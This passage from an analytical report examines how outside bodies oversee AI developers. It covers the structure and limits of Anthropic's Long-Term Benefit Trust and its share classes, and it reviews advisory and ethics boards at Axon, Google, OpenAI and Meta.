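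These assessors could give the SSC some of the expertise it lacks, and the SSC can act on what it hears, whereas OpenAI's well-being council can only advise. But OpenAI chose the assessors and can decide whether to invite them back, much as polluting factories in Gujarat once chose their own auditors. The committee could make the assessors less dependent on the company by selecting them itself and having them report to it directly.

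## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the directors

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect four of the company's seven directors. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, they can't halt a release themselves. To stop a model, they would have to persuade the directors they elect to overrule management, or replace them with people who would.

### Why Anthropic wanted a trust

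Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this legal form is not enough, because it permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. Shareholders normally elect every director, so a director who held back a profitable model could lose the seat at the next election, and the people the delay protected would have no vote.

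Anthropic's trustees can elect and remove certain directors through a special class of shares, now a single Class T share, that gives them no part of the profits. The law professor John Morley and colleagues described the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees own no other shares in Anthropic, so they lose no money if a release is delayed. According to Anthropic, they serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with the company.

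The ban on share ownership addresses a conflict of interest that the stock exchanges' test doesn't cover. But it only removes a reason to approve a dangerous release, and the trustees still need a reason to oppose one. In Beasley's and Klein's studies, companies behaved better where outside directors had more of their own money at stake. Anthropic's trustees can't have that motive, so the design relies on their conscience and concern for their reputations.

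The trustees' one-year terms are a weakness. Jiang and colleagues found that Chinese directors who had no reappointment to lose dissented more. At Anthropic, the other trustees decide whether to reappoint a trustee, which is much better than leaving it to the chief executive, but a trustee who often objects still needs colleagues who will tolerate the objections.

### The trustees and the directors they chose

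The trust has five seats, and four people filled them when Anthropic registered its shares in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, gives their backgrounds:

| Trustee | Background |
|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, formerly at the charity evaluator GiveWell |
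| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security |

Bernanke and Stubbs are recent arrivals. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment on July 9, and Stubbs joined in October.

Anthropic's registration statement describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four cover the last three subjects well, but none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Bernanke, for example, is well placed to ask who would bear the losses if a model disrupted the banks, but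 he is less likely to notice that engineers tested it for the wrong thing. Trustees without expertise in AI safety depend on what the company's staff tell them, which is the difficulty that the research on informed directors describes.

The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Anthropic had announced his appointment as a trustee only in January. Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee, and management may benefit from having someone who knows what the trustees worry about. But the move shows that a trusteeship can lead to a senior job at the company. Formal tests of independence would miss this because they cover past employers, not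 possible future ones. The auditors in Gujarat had a similar reason to stay on good terms with the factories that might hire them again. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two years after they leave would mostly solve the problem.

By Coles and colleagues' measure, the trust is entirely co-opted, because all four trustees joined while Dario Amodei was chief executive. The measure is of little use here, since Amodei has run Anthropic from the start and any trustee would count as co-opted. The founders' role in selecting the first trustees matters more. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, thinks this role could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

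In early October 2026, the trust had also filled only three of its four seats on the company's board, with Netflix cofounder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan (loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected.

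The vacancy mattered because it left the trust's directors with three votes out of six. Under the company charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust therefore had the right to elect a majority of the board, but its directors did not make up a majority of those serving. The registration statement describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes vacant seats.

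### What each class of shares can decide

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. When the company set the terms of the sale, Anthropic (2026) put the price at $83 a share. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares, worth about $94 billion, by the time the offering closed on November 20, according to Anthropic (2026). The registration statement sets out five classes of shares, three of which carry votes but no right to profits:

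| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T (one share) | The trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven cofounders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors |
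| E | Employees other than the cofounders | No | Certain limited matters |

Class T shares give the trustees no say in general shareholder votes, and Class F shares don't let the founders elect or remove the trust's directors. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), points out that the trustees and founders together choose the whole board. According to the filing, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

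The founders' share of the vote far exceeds their stake in the company. Each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, for a total of about 1.7 billion. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders therefore own about a tenth of the company and control 50.1 percent of the general vote. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company and the same share of the vote. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under agreements that the charities can't revoke.

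Two rules limit the founders' share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportion as those of the Class A shareholders, so the public in effect decides. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

After that, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election at a time, according to a Reuters article that KSL published as *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust would then be the most powerful voter in board elections, and public shareholders would elect the remaining directors. Staggered terms make it harder for a hostile buyer to take over the board quickly. They could also make it slower for the trustees to replace directors, unless the trustees can still remove them mid-term.

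In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders would get extra votes for the first time, to help protect them from outside shareholders. Such arrangements are common, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Still, the timing fits Hermalin and Weisbach's model, in which successful chief executives bargain for weaker oversight. The founders' formal power grew as Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in May to roughly $1.4 trillion in November.

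### Who can overrule the trust

Critics suspected for years that the trust could not do much. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the main reason. Morley and colleagues had written that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust and its powers, as a "failsafe" against the trustees, and Anthropic had confirmed that this did not require the trustees' consent. The trust's strength therefore depended on how large the supermajority had to be and who owned the shares. If two or three big investors could reach the threshold together, the trustees would keep their power only as long as those investors allowed it. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders couldn't check.

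The essay also questioned who could hold the trustees to their purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. They do not mention members of the public, although the trust exists largely for the public's benefit.

Another worry was that Wall Street would gain control of the failsafe when the company sold shares. In June 2026, *Harvard Law* ran an article (Gioino, 2026) under a headline that described Anthropic's safety mission as one that "Wall Street can veto".

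By October, the LessWrong writer loops had read Anthropic's amended charter and found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. Those shareholders could convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one only if the trust consented. Any way to dismantle the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement. Rijo reports that Anthropic published that agreement later that month with its registration statement, along with the agreement among the founders.

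The filing settled several of the early doubts. The trust now has the right to elect four of the seven directors, with no expiry date. Amazon and Google, which had seemed most likely to overrule the trustees because of their investments, hold mainly non-voting shares. Public shareholders can't form a supermajority either, because their shares never carry more than 49.9 percent of the general vote.

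But the failsafe still exists, and the founders are now the most important people in it. On Mowshowitz's reading, they can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This makes investors much less of a threat to the trust, but it gives much of the power over the trustees to the founders, whose decisions the trustees most need to check. Two of the seven founders are the chief executive and the president.

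There is a good argument for some failsafe, because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody could otherwise remove a group that had become reckless or corrupt. Fried and Reiter's example of Ben & Jerry's shows what can happen when mission guardians and owners fall out and neither can remove the other. Involving employees also makes sense in principle, because they understand the technology better than public shareholders do and the founders can't overrule the trust on their own.

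The employees' vote is a safeguard only if they would sometimes refuse. OpenAI's staff had no vote on Altman's dismissal in 2023, but their threat to leave decided the matter. Anthropic's Class E shares give its employees a formal role in a similar dispute. Many of them also own ordinary shares, so a long delay to an important model could cost them money. Some presumably joined because of the company's stated concern for safety and might side with the trustees. But employees who leave for a rival developer in protest lose their Class E shares, which would reduce the vote against management.

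### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in two weeks, and the trustees think it is too dangerous. The founders disagree and want to go ahead. The dispute could unfold as follows:

1. The trustees advise the company to wait. They regularly advise its leaders on major decisions about AI's risks, but management can ignore them. In the registration statement, according to Popular AI, Anthropic says that they have no authority over daily management or strategy.
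2. The trustees ask the directors they elected to intervene. A majority of the board can order management to delay the release. These directors don't have to obey the trustees, and they must weigh shareholders' interests as well as the public's.
3. If some of the directors refuse, the trustees remove them and elect others. They don't need the founders' consent.
4. The new majority orders a delay. If the chief executive resists, the board can dismiss him.
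5. The founders look for a way around the board. Their special share doesn't let them remove the trust's directors, so they ask the employees to help them overrule the trust.
6. If the employees agree, the founders win. If not, the delay stands for as long as the trust's directors support it.

The second step is harder than the trust's four seats suggest. The table assumes that the three directors whom the trust did not elect all favor the release, and that the chief executive still breaks ties:

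| Situation | Votes for a delay | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four of the trust's directors want a delay | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| One of the four disagrees | 3 | 4 | Release |
| One of the trust's seats is empty and its three directors want a delay | 3 | 3 | The chief executive decides, so release |

The trustees therefore need all four of their directors. If one seat is empty, they have to fill it first, and the trust left Kreps's seat empty for at least four months. The model would be on sale long before they filled the seat. Anthropic could withdraw it later but could not undo any harm people had already done with it.

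The directors might also not hear about the problem in time. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement that management leave such a decision to the board. Before the filing, however, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The charter that loops examined may explain this report. It required Anthropic to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trustees could then ask their directors to stop the transfer. An ordinary product launch would not obviously require such notice.

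If the dispute reached the fourth step, the trust's directors would face a stronger opponent than OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Altman lost his board seat along with his job and had no special votes. Amodei could remain a director after losing his job, because the founders' share elects directors whom the trust doesn't choose. His fellow founders would still control most of the general vote and could block a merger or any other change requiring shareholder approval.

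Business partners would add to the pressure even without votes. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so a long delay could cost Anthropic some of that funding as well as sales. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, enough to cover a delay of a few months easily, but that it has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Trustees who wanted to hold back a model while rivals released theirs would therefore be opposing the company's stated strategy as well as a launch date.

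The trust's power is better suited to slower decisions. If management neglected safety for a year, the trustees would have time to fill vacancies, question their directors and replace any who had not paid attention. They could elect directors willing to look for a new chief executive. Managers who expect this have a reason to keep the trustees satisfied, even if no director ever loses a seat. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, can delay a launch but can't choose who runs the company.

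### A controlled company with its president on the nominating committee

Anthropic presents the trust as an independent check on management. The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a controlled company, according to Reuters, which exempts it from the rule requiring an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee.

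The harm is probably small for now, because the trustees can elect their four directors whatever the committee thinks, and the founders' votes decide the other three seats. But part-time trustees may well ask the company to suggest candidates. If the committee draws up the list, a member of management will help choose the people who oversee her, much as the chief executives in Coles and colleagues' study approved the candidates for their own boards. The trustees could avoid this by running their own search. The committee would also matter more once the founders' share disappeared, because public shareholders would then vote on candidates for the remaining seats.

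Now that Anthropic is listed, Delaware's 2025 presumption also covers any director the company's board finds independent under Nasdaq's standards. A shareholder who challenges a deal by arguing that a director is too close to the founders will therefore have more to prove.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. Reuters names two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust. No manager sits on it, whereas Altman was one of the first members of OpenAI's safety committee. Narasimhan runs a drug company, so he has long experience of an industry where regulators decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. Neither man is known for technical work on AI. In Agrawal and Chadha's study of corrected accounts, directors' financial expertise seemed to matter more than their independence. If the same is true of AI safety, the committee would benefit from a member who can judge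 test results without help from the company's staff.

The committee's two members would need two more votes to win a majority of the full board. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has not publicly committed to letting its committee halt a release. But if the committee's members see safety test results before each release and pass their concerns on to the trustees, the trustees would at least know when to use their power over the board.

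### The limited rollout of Claude Mythos Preview

The Financial Times, citing an unnamed source, reported that trustees encouraged Anthropic to limit the rollout of its model Claude Mythos Preview. This is the only press report of the trustees influencing a particular release.

The account is plausible. Advice is the easiest thing for the trustees to give, and managers have good reason to listen to people who elect most of the board. Limiting a rollout costs revenue, so if the advice changed the decision, the trustees constrained the company in a way that mattered.

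But no one can show that they did without establishing that management had planned a wider release. Trustees can encourage a decision that managers have already made or were likely to make anyway. Anthropic had its own reasons to be careful, since a serious misuse of the model would have damaged the company just as it prepared to sell shares. The source may also have wanted to make the trustees look active when critics were calling them powerless. Readers can't judge that motive without knowing who the source was.

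The evidence from OpenAI is better, because Kolter described under oath and under his own name his committee's two requests for a delay. No Anthropic trustee has publicly given a comparable account.

The trustees now have a regular opportunity to give one. They contribute the closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year. In a future edition they could describe a decision that management changed, or refused to change, after they objected. A public objection could also carry more weight than private advice, as directors' dissenting votes did in China.

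## Advisory councils and review panels without a vote

Many outsiders who advise AI developers have no formal power, unlike OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees. They can still constrain a company if they persuade its managers or make it damaging for the company to ignore them.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists several sources of pressure on a developer's decision. Advisers can publish their view and hope for a public outcry, or resign in protest. Employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can campaign against the decision. Such outside pressure depends on people learning what the advisers said.

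For a council without a vote, confidentiality terms and the freedom to publish matter more than formal independence. Suppose a new feature would earn a developer $30 million, but news that its advisers had opposed the feature would cost it $100 million in lost business. Managers who care only about money will launch the feature if the chance of the news getting out is below 30 percent. If the advisers can speak freely, that chance might be 60 percent, and the managers would not launch. A strict confidentiality agreement might cut it to 10 percent, and they would launch even if every adviser passed the NYSE's independence test and none had ever met the chief executive.

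The table compares four well-known bodies. Only Meta's can bind the company.

| | Google's external council, 2019 | Axon's AI ethics board, until 2022 | OpenAI's well-being council, from 2025 | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | Google | Axon's directors chose the first ones | OpenAI | A special committee at first, then the board itself |
| What it could decide | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Whether particular content stays on Facebook and Instagram |
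| How the public learned its views | It planned to publish reports, but closed first | Annual reports and members' statements | Press reports | Its rulings |
| Company decisions it changed | None | Several, according to members | Unclear | Individual content decisions |

### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon makes Taser stun guns and is the main US supplier of police body cameras. For about four years it took advice from a board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Schuett and colleagues report that members received $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or about $15,000 a year with two official meetings. That was probably too little to make a law professor afraid of losing the seat. The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, did research for the board and drafted its reports. The group's founder, Barry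 Friedman, chaired the board.

The board had some early success. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members credited the board with influencing Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. They also said Axon had promoted laws on license plate readers and created a second advisory group to represent communities. They acknowledged Axon had rejected their advice on other occasions.

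Axon's relationship with the board broke down over a plan to put Tasers on drones. The board studied the idea for more than a year, and in spring 2022 it considered a small trial in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. Members voted 8 to 4 against the trial. They specified the controls they would want if Axon went ahead anyway, and began writing a public report.

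A gunman then attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, less than ten days later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much broader plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places, where AI surveillance would help activate them. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. According to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without the consultation that the board's operating principles required.

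The prospect of publicity did not deter Smith. Axon disclosed in its announcement, carried by Police Magazine, that most of the board had advised against going ahead with police drones and planned to publish a report that fall. Smith told the Associated Press that week that he was pressing ahead. By Monday, June 6, Axon had halted the plan and nine of the board's twelve members had resigned, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

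The company reversed its decision within days, but the resignations were not the only pressure on it. EFF, a digital rights group that campaigns against armed police robots, attributes the pause to a national backlash. Many people would have objected to Taser drones in schools without hearing from an ethics board. The resignations probably intensified the backlash, because critics could point out that the company's own advisers had "lost faith" in it.

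### What Axon did next

The halt was temporary. In April 2023 Axon wrote on its website that it saw opportunities to develop robots with "less-lethal" weapons. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which could distract people with a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. Axon told The Markup in September that it was still exploring a Taser drone but had no product for sale. The board and the wider backlash had therefore delayed the drone by at least fifteen months but had not persuaded the company that the idea was wrong.

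In November 2026 Axon agreed to a $1.2 billion deal to become the exclusive distributor of drones made by Skydio to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*). According to EFF, Skydio's chief executive had said earlier that year that it was misguided for the company to ban customers from arming its drones. He was answering a question about the military, and a distribution deal is not evidence that Axon will arm police drones. But Axon's drone business is now much larger than it was when the company had an ethics board to consult about drones.

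Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which reviews a limited number of products a year. Axon describes the council as independent, although one of its executive vice presidents leads it. A year later, The Markup found neither the council's reports nor its operating principles on Axon's website, and Axon declined to make members available for interviews. The old board's reports were also gone from the site.

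The former members could still publish, and in January 2023 they released a report on Taser drones. It recommended that any use require local lawmakers' approval and that a human always decide whether to fire. After the board was gone, a foundation that held Axon shares asked other shareholders to vote to end the drone program. It cited the company's failure to consult its advisers, an argument the resignations had given it.

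Axon also returned to facial recognition. In December 2025 it began testing the technology on the body cameras of about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, against watch lists of roughly 7,000 people, according to Sentinel Colorado. The officers did not learn of matches during their shifts, because the police analyzed the results later. Friedman, whose board had advised against the technology in 2019, objected that Axon had not published its evaluations or allowed enough public debate.

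Smith (2025) gave Axon's side in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, writing that the technology had become much more accurate and that the Edmonton trial was research, not a product launch. If accuracy did improve that much, Axon may have followed the reasoning of its old board, which had considered the technology too unreliable. Smith also wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights" from the new council. Without seeing the council's advice, readers can't tell whether it supported the trial, asked for changes or opposed it.

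Axon might also have avoided facial recognition in 2019 without an ethics board. Its rival Motorola says its own ethical principles led it not to use the technology to identify people proactively through body cameras. Several large technology companies also stopped selling facial recognition to police around that time, under pressure from civil liberties groups. The board plausibly still influenced Axon, because the company acted early and members had direct access to its managers, but it can't be credited with all six years of Axon's restraint.

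### Two bodies that ended early

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council had eight members and planned to meet four times a year. Google shut it down about a week after announcing it in 2019. Two controversial appointments led to petitions inside the company, according to Schuett and colleagues. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, announced on Twitter that he was resigning in protest at how Google had set up the council.

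The council's failure shows that an advisory body can lose its credibility before its first meeting. It is not evidence that advice is useless, because the council never had a chance to advise Google on anything. The pressure that forced Google to change course came mostly from its own employees, who had no formal role in overseeing the company and were not independent of it. They had leverage because they were numerous and hard to replace, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

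Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company appoint a separate committee to choose the first members, because managers may lack the time or expertise to choose well. A committee that consulted employees first might have spared Google the embarrassment. But it would not solve the more serious problem, which is that a company can reject candidates who seem likely to cause trouble.

DeepMind Health, a unit of Google's AI company DeepMind that worked with British hospitals, had a panel of independent reviewers. Unlike many advisers, they could publish their criticism, and they did so in annual reports. The panel ended when the unit moved to Google. A right to publish can't protect overseers from a corporate reorganization, which may happen for reasons unrelated to their criticism. A contract that kept the panel in place for a fixed number of years, whoever owned the unit, could have protected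 it.

### OpenAI's council and the adult mode

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025, made up of researchers who study how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health. Their role was to advise the company and "pose questions", according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). OpenAI had already made clear that it would make the decisions, writing in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it "remains accountable for the choices we make".

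Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The plan had surprised the company's employees. OpenAI initially planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then postponed it to early 2026.

OpenAI briefed the council about the plan in January 2026, and members unanimously objected, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to use the feature. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it planned to go ahead. The council has eight members, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's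 adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

The warning about minors was well founded, because OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at one point misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. At that rate, up to 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week would have had access.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to focus on other products. It told the Journal that it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time, according to Futurism's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's Adult Mode*. In late March it put the feature on hold indefinitely. It said it first wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments, as Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported.

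The council got the result it wanted, but several other people wanted it too. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes four sources of resistance:

- *Engineers* found that models trained on sexual content also produced illegal scenarios, which were difficult to filter out.
- *Advisers* warned about unhealthy attachments and their effects on mental health.
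- *Employees* doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission.
- *Investors* saw a risk to the company's reputation for a "relatively small upside".

The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, so it had a strong financial reason to be careful whatever the council thought.

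The reason OpenAI gave in March is some evidence of the council's influence, because emotional attachment was one of the dangers members had raised in January. But many critics shared that concern, and a company retreating for commercial reasons might well prefer to cite the need for research. The Journal's account of the council's objections came out after the early March postponement, so the publicity can't explain that delay, though it may have contributed to the indefinite hold later that month.

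The order of events reflects worse on OpenAI than the outcome does. Altman announced the feature on the council's first public day, and the company asked for the council's views three months later, after it had decided to proceed. An adviser consulted that late has to persuade managers to withdraw a public promise, which is much harder than persuading them not to make it.

### Binding decisions about single posts

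Meta's Oversight Board hears disputes about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Its decisions bind the company, and in 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board with such a power. They describe a structure that protects it in several ways:

1. Meta funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a separate company that runs the board. Meta therefore can't cut the budget, then $20 million a year, in response to a single unwelcome ruling.
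2. Members have contracts with that separate company instead of with Meta. They serve three-year terms, and can have two more.
3. A committee of the board selects new members. Other members, Meta's directors and the general public can suggest candidates.
4. A majority of the members present decides a case.

The separation is incomplete, because Meta appoints the trustees who manage the company that employs the board's services. Members also reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work, far more than Axon's advisers did. A member who depends on that income might hope to serve all three terms. The trust makes members less likely to lose their positions for ruling against Meta, but Meta still funds their pay.

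Schuett and colleagues point out that even a board whose decisions are contractually binding can't physically make a company obey. The worst legal consequence of disobeying is liability for breach of contract, which a company might accept if a decision threatened a large part of its revenue.

The board's narrow remit makes such a conflict unlikely. Restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying an AI model for two months could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta's willingness to accept rulings on posts is therefore weak evidence that it or any other developer would accept an outsider's ruling on a release. For this reason, Schuett and colleagues expected many companies to oppose ethics boards with binding powers. OpenAI's safety committee now has such a power, but its members are directors, not outside experts under contract.

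Developers could copy two features of this arrangement without giving up much, since they would still make the final decision. Funding an advisory council several years in advance would make it harder to punish, and letting members choose their successors would make it harder for managers to fill it with their supporters.

### Candor and the freedom to publish

Councils may hear things that a stricter overseer would not. Adams and Ferreira's theory of friendly boards applies even more strongly to advisers without a vote, who can't take over a decision. The members who resigned from Axon's board wrote that it had given them an "unparalleled view" of products that companies were still considering. Most outsiders, including regulators, learn about a product much later, after the company has spent money on it and has more reason to defend it.

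Early access is especially useful if advisers know things that managers don't. An expert on adolescent mental health may see why a feature is risky when engineers see only a problem of age verification. If managers accept the point at the design stage, a small change may be enough. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says the company worked with experts from its council on a "trusted contact" feature for adult users. Members may have influenced the design considerably, but the company already wanted the feature, so the example is weak evidence that they could change a plan it was reluctant to change.

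The same theory implies that publicity also has a drawback, because managers will tell advisers less if they expect everything they say to be published. A company might show its council a half-finished plan under a promise of confidentiality, but only the finished product without one. Yet if advisers must keep everything secret, managers have little reason to listen to them.

For several years, Axon's board had a workable compromise in which members saw unreleased products and also published reports. A developer could write a similar arrangement into its council's rules. Members might keep technical details and launch dates secret, but publish their recommendation and the company's reply within, say, six months. They would also need the right to announce their resignation and give the reason in general terms. Publishing on a website the company does not control would prevent their reports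 from disappearing as those of Axon's board did.

Advisers also need information from more than one source. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company might withhold facts, delay them or bury them in long documents, sometimes without meaning to. They recommend that advisers build relationships with trusted employees and compare what different people tell them. Advisers could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. After OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, however, employees at any developer might want a written guarantee before confiding in a council that management chose.

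Rules about meetings can matter as much as rules about secrecy. If a council meets twice a year and only the company can call an extra meeting, managers can announce a plan before the council discusses it. Axon's council members were in ad hoc contact between meetings, yet Smith still announced the school drones without consulting them. A right to call an urgent meeting would not have stopped him, but the members could have used it to object formally to the new plan before the announcement.

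Schuett and colleagues add that a company should not be able to remove members because of their substantive decisions. This protects an adviser who wants to stay and argue. A threat to resign helps only if the departure would attract attention, so it works best for well-known advisers and when several leave together. A serious drawback is that the advisers most willing to object leave first. Three members of Axon's board did not sign the resignation statement, and a year later the board's successor had no public record of disagreeing with the company.

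### Borrowed credibility

A company can benefit from its advisers' reputations without following their advice. Suppose a developer appoints respected psychologists to a council and mentions them whenever a journalist asks about children's safety. Parents may reasonably assume that the psychologists approved the product. If the psychologists actually opposed it in a confidential meeting, the public is less well informed than it would be without the council.

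OpenAI's council came close to this situation in January 2026. The public knew the council existed but learned of its objection only when the Journal reported it. Axon's successor council raises a similar concern, because Smith cited its insights to support a controversial trial without publishing them. Scholars call the use of ethical principles mainly for public relations "ethics washing".

A council can also make a company's own staff less careful. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they assume the ethics board will do it. A board of part-time members may have time only for a quick check, so the product could get less scrutiny than it did before the board existed. Schuett and colleagues suggest telling staff clearly what the board does and does not examine.

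Some former members of Axon's board came to doubt the whole approach. The law professor Ryan Calo told The Markup that ethics was important but that "law needs to be a backstop". Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project who worked with the board, found it troubling that society relied on companies to set up advisory boards to address the harms of their own products. Their doubts are more credible because they had been involved with the board for years and had seen some of their advice succeed.

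The objection is strongest where a council takes the place of a law. It is weaker where no law is likely soon, because removing the council would leave the decision entirely to managers. Schuett and colleagues take a middle position and treat ethics boards as an additional layer of defense. That seems right if the company does not overstate how much protection the board adds. A developer could state in every announcement that mentions its council whether members saw the product, what they recommended and whether the company agreed.

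### Influence that stays out of the news

Successful advice can stay private, as OpenAI's two delays nearly did, so the known cases probably understate how often advice works. Suppose a council opposes ten plans, persuades the company to change eight of them, loses one argument in private and resigns over the tenth. The public record might contain only the resignation, and readers would conclude that the company ignored its advisers.

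The resignation statement from members of Axon's board contains one of the fullest lists of decisions the board had influenced, so some of its successes became better known because it had failed. The members who resigned had an interest in presenting their years on the board as worthwhile, but by then they had little reason to flatter Axon.

Companies publicize some successes themselves. Schuett and colleagues note that an internal review committee at DeepMind played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its members were employees, so they were not independent, though they presumably knew the project better than outsiders could. A company has much more reason to publicize a careful review that accompanied a celebrated release than to reveal that its advisers persuaded it to abandon a profitable plan.
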